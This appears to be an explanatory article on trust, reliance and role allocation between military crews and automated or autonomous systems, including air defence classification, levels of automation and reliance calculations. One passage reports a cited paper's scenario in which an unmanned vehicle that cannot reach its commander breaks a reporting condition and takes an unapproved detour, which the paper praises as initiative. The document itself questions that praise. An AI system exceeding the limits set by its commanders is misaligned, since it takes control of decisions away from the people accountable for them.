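# Trust and Role Allocation Between Military Crews and Autonomous Systems

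## What trust, reliance and role allocation mean for a military crew

Military crews share more and more of their work with machines. Autopilots fly aircraft, computers in air defence batteries sort radar tracks into friendly and hostile, robots scout ahead of infantry squads, and warning receivers sound when a missile approaches. Researchers who work on trust and role allocation study how crews come to depend on these machines, how designers and commanders divide tasks between people and machines, and what happens when a crew depends on a machine too much or too little. Much of the field grew out of work on factory controls and airline cockpits, and a good part of its evidence still comes from civilians.

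Suppose a track appears on an air defence battery's radar and the computer labels it a ballistic missile. If the label is right, the operator has seconds to fire, but the track may be a friendly aircraft returning to base. The operator cannot see the object and has only the label, the track's speed and height, whether it returns a coded IFF (identification friend or foe) reply, and memory of how often the computer was right in training. Rejecting a correct label lets the missile through to the troops below, while accepting a wrong one can kill an allied pilot, as happened when US Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003.

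Part of that decision was made earlier, when people chose to have the computer propose and the person approve, and wrote the rules for when the computer may fire unless the person stops it. Those were choices about role allocation, which means deciding which tasks the crew does, which the machine does, and who may change the arrangement. Engineers often describe the result as a level of automation, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. The division can change during a mission if the system uses adaptive automation, which takes over tasks or returns them according to the operator's state or the situation. A handoff is the moment a task passes between person and machine. It is voluntary if the person chooses it and forced if the system does.

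### Automation, trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later work takes its vocabulary, defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". Both the labelling computer and a simple autopilot fit this definition. Autonomy is harder to define. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reserves the word for systems that learn from the information they take in and permanently change what they can do, and treats self-governance as the main difference from automation. Armed forces use the word more loosely, for almost any machine that pursues a goal for some time without new instructions. The stricter sense matters to a crew because a learning system changes, so a soldier who knew it well last month may hardly know it now.

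Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions are necessary, because an operator who was certain that the label was correct would not need trust, and one who had nothing to lose from an error would hardly be trusting.

Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the machine without overriding it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which they treat as an attitude, using a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic mode and intend to use it, yet lack the time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. An overloaded operator may also leave a task to a machine they distrust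 because they have no attention to spare. The organisational psychologist Roger Mayer and his colleagues, whose 1995 model many researchers use, instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention, so two studies of "trust" may be measuring different things.

Researchers also separate reliance from compliance, a distinction that Meyer introduced for warning systems in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. A helicopter crew complies when it breaks away at the sound of a missile alarm, and relies when it flies on because the alarm is silent. Compliance is dangerous when alarms are false, and reliance is dangerous when alarms fail to sound. Delegation is more deliberate than either because the person hands over a task they could have done themselves. Kohn and colleagues regard it as a strong sign of trust for that reason.

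### When trust and capability do not match

Trust helps a crew only if it matches what the machine can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See call this match calibration. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust falls short of it. They also use the term resolution for how finely trust follows changes in capability. Resolution is poor if a system's identification labels become far less accurate in heavy jamming and the operator's trust barely changes. Their third term, functional specificity, is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions. For example, an operator can trust a radar to detect an object but doubt its identification of that object.

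Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the resulting failures their usual names. Misuse is overreliance on a machine, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Lee and See's civilian examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Disuse is neglect of a machine that would have helped, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a brief on the US military's plans for AI, instead uses "abuse" for overreliance by users, which hides the designer's share in the failure.

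False alarms are the common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and often arise because designers ignore how rare the event is. An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that one track in a thousand is hostile, and that a detector flags 99 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If p is the proportion of hostile tracks, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

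hp / (hp + f(1 − p)) = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999) ≈ 0.09.

A detector that can accurately be described as 99 per cent accurate can still produce about ten false alarms for every real one. A crew that learns to ignore its alarms is responding sensibly to experience, but will probably ignore a real one too.

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong alert or recommendation. Konaev and colleagues describe a simulator experiment that tested 25 pilots for both. The pilots missed 55 per cent of the automation failures planted in the flight. All of them shut down an engine when a false alert warned that it was on fire, though its other readings were normal. Pilots train to act promptly on fire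 warnings, so it is hard to tell how far they were trusting the machine and how far they were following a drill. More experienced pilots were less likely to detect the failures, which suggests that experience does not prevent automation bias.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes both to how people divide their attention. A complacent operator does not watch the machine closely enough, which the review finds happens when manual tasks compete with the automated one. Workload, the mental demand of an operator's tasks, is therefore part of the explanation. An operator with one screen to watch may notice a failing computer but miss the same failure while also answering two radios.

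The out-of-the-loop problem develops more slowly. A person who only monitors an automated process loses practice in doing it by hand and loses situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is going on, understand it and predict what comes next. When the machine fails, the person has to take over a situation they have not been following. According to NASA lecture slides, a higher degree of automation brings larger benefits while it works and larger problems when it fails. A crew can therefore be less prepared for the rare failures of a very good machine than for those of a mediocre one.

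### What is different about military crews

Most of these ideas come from civilian work, where machines fail through wear, bad weather or bad design. A military crew also faces an opponent who looks for ways to make its machines fail. Konaev and colleagues point out that machine learning systems are vulnerable to this. For example, researchers have altered an image of a turtle, invisibly to the human eye, so that an algorithm classified it as a gun. An enemy can also jam a sensor, fly an unfamiliar profile or imitate a friendly one. A machine's reliability last month is therefore weak evidence of its reliability today, and trust that was well calibrated in training may be badly calibrated at the start of a war.

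The events that matter are also rare and ambiguous. An air defence crew may spend months watching harmless traffic. Feedback is poor because an operator who holds fire may never find out what the track was. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had a whole day to check the ship's position by other means, but a battery operator has only seconds, and checking leaves less time to shoot.

The evidence on how danger affects trust is mixed. Konaev and colleagues cite research in which people under stress, in emergencies or doing several things at once followed a machine's recommendation even when other indicators contradicted it. Kohn and colleagues cite work in which people relied more on themselves when the risk was high. Both findings may be right. A frightened person with time to act may want to keep control, while an overloaded person may accept whatever answer is on the screen. An air defence crew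 under missile attack is both frightened and overloaded, so neither finding is enough to predict whether it will rely on the system.

Rank can make it harder to question a machine. Patriot operators, for example, are fairly junior in age and rank, and one who doubts the system may have to contradict an officer who has already acted on its output. Age may also affect trust. In a global survey of 18,000 adults that Konaev and colleagues cite, younger generations trusted AI more than older ones did. The survey does not show whether today's young soldiers will keep that attitude as they age and rise to command.

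Training might correct much of this, but it seldom reproduces combat. Peacetime exercises rarely include an enemy who has studied the system for a year, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder arriving during a missile raid. More training does not always help either. The studies that Konaev and colleagues review found that familiarity can reduce complacency, because users learn how reliable the system is, but can also increase overreliance, because they grow used to it.

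### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly and most often measure it by asking people. Kohn and colleagues describe sixteen kinds of self-report measure, from a single question ("how much do you trust this system?") to 40-item questionnaires. The most used published one is a twelve-item checklist that covers both trust and distrust, but researchers more often write their own scales, which makes their results hard to compare with those of other studies. Questionnaires cost little and fit almost any task, but they either interrupt the task or come after it and depend on memory. The twelve-item checklist is also biased towards positive answers. A more serious problem for predicting conduct in action is that people's answers may not match what they do. The paper *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* collects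 several studies that found such a mismatch, including one on a conversational bot in which the researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

Another approach is to record how often people accept a recommendation, leave the machine alone, take back control or stop to check, and how long they take to decide. Most tasks already produce these records, which do not depend on people's honesty or memory. However, the records do not show why people acted as they did. Two operators may both leave a task to the machine, one because she trusts it and the other because he is too busy to do anything else, and their data would look identical. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* concludes that trust and reliance generally rise together but that the strength of the link varies widely. It also notes evidence that the link grows stronger as combat systems become more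 complex and situations more novel, which would make attitudes matter most where crews have the least experience.

Physiological measures record the body's responses while a person works. Eye tracking has the strongest case as a measure of trust, because people look more often at a machine they trust less. Heart rate and sweating are harder to interpret because they also respond to stress and workload, both of which would be high in combat. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two earlier experiments. In one, drivers' eye movements agreed with their ratings of an automated parking system. In the other, with a self-driving golf cart, heart measures, questionnaires and behaviour showed little agreement, perhaps because they covered different periods.

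Their own experiment looked for trust in the brain's electrical activity. Volunteers watched a simulated algorithm make mistakes in a simple letter task. One late brain response to these mistakes was larger when the algorithm was right 90 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent of the time. Two earlier error signals did not change with reliability, and the late response tracked people's trust ratings in only one condition. The volunteers had no decisions to make, so the result concerns surprise at a machine's error more than reliance on the machine. Kohn and colleagues advise researchers to combine behaviour with questionnaires and to use most physiological measures as support, which seems sound for military work too.

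### What each kind of evidence can show

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set the machine's reliability and change one feature at a time, which lets them show that the feature caused a change in trust or performance. However, the participants are often students, and the risk is a lost bonus or a simulated bomb hitting a virtual convoy. Flight tests put trained pilots in real aircraft, with real acceleration and a real chance of collision, but they are expensive, so few pilots take part, and safety rules exclude the most dangerous situations. Exercises include whole units with commanders, radios, terrain and fatigue, which laboratory experiments and flight tests leave out. They usually lack a comparison group, and participants know that the opposing force is not trying to kill them.

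Field studies can show how trust changes over months or years of service, but the researcher cannot vary the machine's reliability or easily separate its effect from that of a new commander or training course. Interviews can reveal the reasons for people's behaviour, and sometimes problems that no researcher thought to ask about. However, they involve few people, who may misremember events or be reluctant to criticise their own service. Surveys reach far more people and show how common a view is, but many cover machines that the respondents have never used, so the answers are a poor guide to how people would act with a real one.

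Accident investigations come closest to combat, since some examine decisions that led to deaths. They can reconstruct events in detail, from the design of a display to an order given seconds before the shot. But inquiries open after a crew has trusted a wrong label, and rarely after it has trusted a correct one. They can therefore explain how overtrust killed someone, but not how often the same trust saved lives. Investigators also know the outcome when they begin, so a warning sign that seems obvious to them may have been one of dozens on the crew's screen.

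## Models for dividing tasks between crew and machine

The oldest model still in use comes from air traffic control. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of a future air navigation system, and one chapter included a list of eleven statements about which jobs suit people and which suit machines. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list means that a designer should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator.

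Fitts and his co-authors compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that they could not foresee what engineers would build later. Some entries in their list are now out of date, since any laptop stores and retrieves more than a person can. De Winter and Dodou (2011) record in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that critics also objected that the list assigns each task permanently to either a person or a machine, ignores tasks that both or neither do well, and leaves out fatigue, motivation and learning.

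A more basic objection to the comparison is that a machine can't take over a person's task and leave everything else as it was. Researchers call the belief that it can the "substitution myth". If a computer takes over the classification of radar tracks, for example, the operator must now judge whether the computer is right. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, make the same point against buyers who expect automation to shrink crews and shorten training.

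De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a theory of why designers automate what they do, not as a guide to designing new systems. They add that more complex alternatives tend to cover narrow cases and have mostly been used only in laboratories. The list explains reasonably well why computers, rather than people, calculate missile trajectories. It is less useful for allocating a task such as classifying an aircraft, where the computer is faster but the operator may know that a friendly patrol is due back.

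### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of ten levels. In its usual later form it runs as follows:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
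5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts and then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without reference to the person.

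The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for weapons. If an operator is talking on the radio and doesn't respond when the computer proposes a shot, the missile stays on its launcher at level 5 but launches at level 6. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differ in roughly this way.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, because a single number cannot describe a system that automates one part of a job heavily and another hardly at all. The ten-level scale fits the last two stages best. In the first two, a computer at a low level might highlight some data and leave the rest visible, while one at a high level might filter data out or merge them into one value.

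An invented air defence battery shows how the stages combine.

| Stage | Task | Level | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Detection | Very high: the computer steers the radar, forms tracks and discards returns it rates as clutter | See the tracks, but not the discarded returns |
| Analysing | Classification | High: the computer merges speed, height, course and IFF reply into one label | Open the track's data and change the label |
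| Deciding | Recommendation | Level 4: the computer proposes one target and one launcher | Accept, refuse or choose another target |
| Acting | Firing | Level 5: the computer launches only after approval | Approve or withhold approval |

An officer describing this battery could truthfully report that a human decides on every shot. Whether that decision protects anyone depends on the rows above it. Let e be the share of friendly aircraft that the computer labels hostile and proposes to shoot, and c the share of those errors that the operator catches before approving. The share of friendly aircraft that the battery fires on is then

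e(1 − c).

Suppose the computer labels one friendly aircraft in 200 as hostile. An operator who can check the label against flight plans and talk to the neighbouring unit by voice might catch 80 per cent of these errors, which leaves 1 wrong shot per 1,000 friendly aircraft. An operator who has only the label and the data behind it might catch 10 per cent, which leaves 4.5 per 1,000. The firing stage is at level 5 in both cases, but the first operator also has evidence that doesn't come from the computer.

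An operator's check on the computer can be less independent than it seems. If the computer labelled a track hostile partly because no IFF reply came back, an operator who notices the missing reply has no new evidence. The operator also cannot approve or refuse a shot at something the filter has removed. A battery can thus keep a person at the trigger while the first two stages, detection and classification, settle most outcomes. Giving the operator more formal authority at the fourth stage, firing, will then change little. The remedy is to give the operator other sources of information and time to use them, although in a missile raid taking that time may mean missing an interception.

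Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing each level of automation first by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and manual skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. In the battery above, automatic detection lowers workload, since no crew could plot that many returns by hand. Automatic classification also lowers workload, but it leaves the crew somewhat less practiced and less vigilant.

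Such predictions may not hold outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Kaber's view carries some weight because he helped develop such models. The four stages remain useful for describing what a system does, but designers should treat predictions based on them about people as hypotheses to test with the actual crew.

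### Shifting tasks during a mission

A level of automation fixed during design may suit a quiet patrol and fail in a raid. Researchers dissatisfied with Fitts's list proposed that tasks either party can do acceptably should move between them. With adaptable automation, the person reassigns the task, for example by handing the radios to the computer when a second threat appears. With adaptive automation, the system reassigns it in response to a trigger such as a falling performance score, a physiological sign of overload or a missile launch. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-automation interaction research*, trace how this idea developed alongside attempts to classify operators' mental states while they work.

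With adaptable automation, the operator decides when to hand over a task and so knows who is doing it. But deciding to delegate takes attention, and operators have the least to spare when they are overloaded and delegation would help most. Adaptive automation removes that burden by reassigning tasks itself, but it can surprise the crew. A pilot may find that the aircraft has taken over or returned a task unprompted, and must then work out who is doing what. Experiments on shifting tasks in flight compare the two arrangements directly.

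Designers also need a rule for how a trigger changes the division of tasks, and they can reach opposite rules from the same measurement. The usual rule gives the machine more to do when the operator is overloaded. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes a model in which the machine's authority falls when the operator's load passes a threshold, because an overloaded person can no longer supervise it. The first rule guards against unfinished tasks and the second against uncaught errors.

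Their model also ties authority to trust. The machine's authority changes at the rate

k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ,

where T is the operator's trust, S is the degree to which person and machine share one picture of the situation, and σ is the uncertainty of the environment. Maathuis and Cools tried it on an imaginary staff planning a cyber attack on an air defence network in a coastal city. They set the three weights at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, and started with trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The opening rate is therefore 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18. The brake for uncertainty only cancels the contribution of shared awareness, so the machine gains authority for as long as there is any trust at all.

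In the simulated hour, the machine's authority rose gradually for about thirty minutes. Then trust collapsed, and the machine lost authority faster than the model's built-in oversight could taper it. The run used assumed numbers and no human participants, so it is not evidence of how real staff officers behave. It does show that this kind of rule risks returning work to the crew all at once, during the most confusing minutes of the mission.

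Delegation interfaces are meant to keep the person in charge without making them manage every detail. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman set out the idea in a 2007 article and compared it to a sports team's playbook. A captain calls a play by name, and the players, who have practised it, fill in their own movements. An operator of several drones might call "watch this road" and leave the choice of aircraft, routes and heights to the software. The operator can also add conditions, such as keeping clear of a village, or specify one leg of the route and leave the rest open. The software checks whether a plan can meet these requirements and shows the operator the plan before starting.

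The approach is adaptable automation in which the person chooses how much to specify each time. It depends on a shared vocabulary, because a play is useful only if the software does what the crew expects when they call it. It suits foreseen situations, but a crew that meets a new threat may have no play for it and must then either specify everything by hand, with little time, or call the nearest play and hope that it fits.

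### The case against levels, and designing for interdependence

A task force of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's scientific advisory board, reviewed the many studies of levels of autonomy that the US armed forces had funded. The co-chairs' memo in its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), calls such schemes "counter-productive" because they focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator, and because they wrongly suggest that a vehicle can run at one level for a whole mission. The task force recommended that designers instead explicitly allocate each cognitive function to a person or computer, let the allocation vary with the mission phase and echelon of command, and make the trade-offs visible. For example, a drone might fly itself along a route while a pilot steers its camera and an officer elsewhere interprets the images.

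Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, took up the board's findings and added their own objections. They argue that levels of autonomy cannot always be ranked, because a machine can be high on one quality and low on another. They distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to do it without outside control. Giving a machine more freedom than its ability justifies is overtrust, while giving it too little wastes that ability, as when NASA, fearing a costly failure, had a large team of engineers micromanage its early Mars rovers. Both qualities also depend on the setting. A thermostat works well alone in a house but would fail outdoors in Antarctica.

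These criticisms apply more to the use of a single scale for a whole vehicle than to the four-stage model. Parasuraman and colleagues already allowed different levels for different functions, and they accepted that automation changes human work and adds demands for coordination. The Defense Science Board itself blamed part of the trouble on a misreading of Sheridan's scale. Anyone who allocates functions explicitly must still specify whether the computer may fire only if the operator approves or may fire unless the operator vetoes, which is the difference between levels 5 and 6. The scale remains a convenient language for rules of engagement, but it is a poor plan for building a machine because it does not specify what the operator must see to use the authority it grants.

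Matthew Johnson, a co-author of "Seven Deadly Myths", developed coactive design with Bradshaw and others for robots that work closely with people. A designer lists the steps of a job in a table and notes who could perform each one, who would do it better (Fitts's question) and who could help. The designer then works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other for that help to work.

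In the hypothetical battery, the computer would still classify tracks, and the operator would support it with knowledge of friendly flights. This requires the display to show which cues produced the label (observability), the operator to know which conditions tend to mislead the computer (predictability), and a correction to change the label before the recommendation stage uses it (directability). The analysis therefore produces requirements for the display and software, whereas a level of automation only describes how tasks are divided. These requirements matter because, as Bradshaw and colleagues argue, a colleague who performs well alone but cannot coordinate with others burdens a team under pressure.

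Interdependence also has drawbacks. Each link between person and machine takes attention and often needs a radio channel, which an enemy can jam. When a warhead is seconds from impact, the crew and the machine have little time to support each other. Coactive design can still be useful there if the designer moves the person's contribution earlier, for instance to setting rules on which approach corridors belong to friendly aircraft, but the value of that contribution depends on how well the crew forecasts the battle.

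### Tool, teammate or working dog

The models above do not settle whether the crew should treat the machine as a tool or a teammate. On the traditional view it is a tool, and a soldier is responsible for using it just as for using a rifle. Others call it a teammate, but in different senses. Bradshaw and colleagues use "team player" for a machine whose state and next action people can observe and predict, a definition that does not depend on feelings on either side. The dispute is over a stronger sense, in which soldiers are expected to regard the machine as a partner.

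In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that soldiers treat an opaque AI system as a handler treats a combat assault dog. Handlers cannot see into the dog's mind, but they know from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and they are responsible for taking off its muzzle. Wood rejects the model of AI as a tool because operators cannot fully predict an opaque system. He criticizes the comparison to child soldiers for bringing in moral wrongs that do not apply and assuming too much unpredictability. He also faults the comparison of human and machine to a centaur for hiding the fact that the machine carries out processes on its own.

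Under Wood's approach, future operators should join the system's training, see its errors, try to trick it, and take part in repairs and retraining after each mission. A unit that receives a finished system would miss all of this. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and for personnel who understand the technology, and Wood offers his approach as one way to get them.

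Wood himself lists several of the analogy's limits. One dog's error does not spread to other dogs, but a fault in networked software can spread through a whole fleet, and an enemy can corrupt the system's training data. Soldiers may also grow too fond of the machine. He cites a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot. As a remedy, Wood suggests pairing each handler with a program that can move between replaceable bodies.

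To show that familiarity builds trust, Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but he concedes in a note that owners are not always as good at predicting what the animals will do. If the same is true of handlers, they might come to trust their systems more without getting better at judging when to trust them. A software update could also suddenly make their experience obsolete, a problem dog handlers do not face. Wood argues from analogy and did not test crews, so it is an open question whether handlers would judge their systems better than ordinary operators do.

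*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying mission command to autonomous systems. Under this doctrine, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates choose the means. Debates on autonomous weapons have long centred on "meaningful human control", which the paper defines as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. It objects that such supervision needs a link the enemy can jam and gives up the speed for which armies want autonomy. The commander can have confidence in the machine, but the machine cannot trust anyone, so the model leaves out the mutual trust that the doctrine expects among soldiers.

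A fictional casualty evacuation illustrates the idea. An unmanned ground vehicle offers a commander three routes. The commander picks the partly concealed one and orders the vehicle to report any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, which it may accept without approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle requests guidance, gets no connection and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision afterwards, and the wounded soldier reaches the surgeons.

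The structure resembles a playbook call with conditions attached, but here the vehicle breaks one of them. Hepworth and colleagues count this as disciplined initiative, the freedom a good subordinate takes when circumstances change. A sceptic could reply that the order required only a report, and that the choice is easy when a casualty would otherwise lie in the open. If the limit protected a village from an armed drone, few commanders would want software to relax it because the radio had failed. The proposal therefore needs someone to decide, before the mission, which limits a machine may exceed when out of contact and which it may never exceed.

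The two proposals disagree most sharply about comparing autonomous systems to dogs. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weights familiar data. The soldiers take this for affection and begin to treat the vehicle like a military working dog. Hepworth and colleagues present this as a warning about misreading a machine, while Wood considers the comparison, if narrowed, a good place to start. Wood agrees that handlers must understand that the system is not an agent, but he also wants them to view it as a collaborator, and a tired soldier may not be able to do both.

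Whichever image an army adopts, it will have to assign blame when the machine errs. Wood holds the handler responsible, while Hepworth and colleagues hold the command structure around the system responsible. The handler's share of the blame is hard to justify if, as in the hypothetical battery, other people set the levels for detection and classification and the handler had only a label and a button.

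## Models of trust and of when relying on a machine is justified

A soldier who is responsible for a machine's mistakes has to judge how much to rely on it. Psychologists have modelled how people make that judgement. A simple calculation shows when relying on the machine would be worthwhile, but people's trust does not always match the result.

### What trust rests on

In Lee and See's account, operators base their trust in a machine on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliably it has met the operator's goals so far. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the crew is using it for that. An air defence operator might trust a classification computer because it made few mistakes in a month of exercises, because she knows which cues it uses and thinks they are sound,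 or because the army bought it to identify the missiles she expects.

These grounds for trust fail in different circumstances. A good record in exercises is weak evidence if the enemy flies something new. An operator who understands the process can foresee some errors. For example, she can see that software which weighs speed and angle of descent may mistake a diving friendly jet for a missile. Knowing the purpose helps her notice when her unit has begun to use the computer for something else. Lee and See conclude that trust based on several grounds can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be fragile, but much of the research they cite for this concerns trust between people.

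Researchers once expected trust in a machine to grow as trust between people does, starting with observation of its behavior and ending in general faith. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose instead began with faith and judged its dependability and predictability later. Military crews are often in this position, because they are briefed on a machine before they see it work.

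Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, applied the same three grounds to test flights of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. The team, from a Toronto company, Canada's defence research agency and the Canadian air force, traced how trust shifted as the underlying factors changed. The case study covered normal flights, so it provides little evidence about trust after a serious failure.

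People can process this information by reasoning from evidence, judging by category (a trusted maker, a certified system) or responding by feeling, which Lee and See consider the strongest influence on behaviour. In one experiment they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect. Reassurance from an outgoing crew could therefore undo caution that the incoming crew had correctly learned.

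In 2015 Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Zhang et al., who used the scheme to study automated vehicles, link this tendency to culture, age and gender. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and danger. Learned trust comes from experience with machines. An operator might be wary of computers in general, trust a particular system after a year of exercises, and trust it less during a raid.

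Trust in a machine seems to depend more on experience with it than on a person's disposition. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis in which trust correlated at 0.60 with the robot's performance and at only 0.22 with people's own characteristics. People disposed to trust machines are also not necessarily gullible. In a study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4 per cent of automation failures, against 18.7 per cent for those who scored low. Choosing sceptical recruits is therefore an uncertain way to prevent overtrust.

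### When relying on the machine pays

Suppose the machine gives the right answer with probability r, and an operator working alone does so with probability h. Doing the task oneself costs c in time and attention, and an error costs L. The expected cost of relying on the machine is then (1 − r)L, while the expected cost of doing the task is (1 − h)L + c. Relying pays when

(1 − r)L < (1 − h)L + c, or r > h − c/L.

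If an operator is right 95 per cent of the time and the effort of doing the task counts for a tenth as much as the loss from an error, c/L is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. A machine that is right 88 per cent of the time is then worth using, although it is worse than the operator. If more serious errors reduce c/L to 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.94 and the operator should do the task by hand. The level of reliability that justifies trust therefore varies with the task. Lee and See report estimates of 60, 70 and 90 per cent for the reliability below which trust falls sharply, and differences in task demands may explain part of that spread.

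Operators do not know r or h, so they rely on their trust in the machine and their confidence in themselves. According to Lee and See, operators tend to choose manual control when their self-confidence is high and their trust is low, and the automatic controller when their self-confidence is low. Self-confidence is often biased, and in one study people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well. If c/L is 0.01, an operator who is right 95 per cent of the time but believes it is 98 per cent will require a machine that is right 97 per cent of the time, and will reject one at 96 per cent that would have done better than the operator.

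The rule leaves out a choice that crews often have, which is to use the machine and check it. If a check costs m and catches a share k of the machine's errors, it pays when

k(1 − r)L > m.

With k at 0.5, a check is worth up to 5 per cent of the loss from an error if the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, but only up to 0.05 per cent if it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Some apparent complacency is therefore sensible. Lee and See report a similar argument by the psychologist Neville Moray, that operators who seldom look at a reliable machine may be balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of failure.

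Time pressure can lower h. An operator who is right 95 per cent of the time with two minutes to think might manage 70 per cent with ten seconds, and a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time would be the better choice. For this reason, some researchers would give automation final authority over decisions that leave people too little time. But r is an average over past cases, and an enemy will look for the cases in which the machine does worst. The rule also assigns the same loss L to every error, although an air defence crew can make two very different ones, shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through.

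### When hostile tracks are rare

As with the 99 per cent accurate detector described earlier, most alarms are false when threats are rare, but not during a raid. In the following invented example, a battery's computer flags 99 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of friendly ones. The example compares two days that differ only in the number of hostile tracks.

| | Quiet day | Raid |
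|---|---|---|
| Friendly tracks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hostile tracks | 2 | 20 |
| Correct "hostile" labels | 1.98 | 19.8 |
| False "hostile" labels | 5 | 5 |
| Share of "hostile" labels that are right | 28% | 80% |

On the quiet day the computer produces about five false alarms for every two true ones, yet it labels 99.5 per cent of all tracks correctly. A computer that called every track friendly would be right 99.8 per cent of the time but would miss every hostile one. An operator who put 0.995 into the reliance rule as r would always follow the "hostile" label, which is wrong nearly three times in four. The "friendly" label is wrong only about once in 50,000 times, so it deserves far more trust.

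Suppose the crew must decide whether to fire using only the computer's label. Firing has the lower expected loss when the chance that the track is hostile, times the harm of letting it through, exceeds the chance that it is friendly, times the harm of shooting it down. On the quiet day, letting a hostile through must be at least 2.5 times as bad as killing a friendly crew for firing to be the better choice. During the raid, it need only be a quarter as bad. Firing can therefore be justified on one day and not on another, even with the same computer and the same error rates. This matters when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, as they did over Iraq in 2003.

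Independent evidence, which reduced wrong shots in the hypothetical battery, also makes the label more useful here. Suppose the crew can call a neighbouring unit that recognises 90 per cent of friendly aircraft and mistakes 5 per cent of hostile ones for friendly. If the neighbour does not depend on the same computer, the tracks still treated as hostile after the call on the quiet day include 1.88 hostile ones and 0.5 friendly ones. The share that are really hostile rises from 28 to 79 per cent.

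### How trust rises and falls

A crew cannot look up these probabilities and has to learn from what it sees. Moray and John Lee studied that learning in a simulated pasteurisation plant with automatic controllers that sometimes failed. Trust fell over some time after a fault and recovered slowly, and a simple equation described the pattern well. In its general form,

Tₖ₊₁ = aTₖ + bPₖ,

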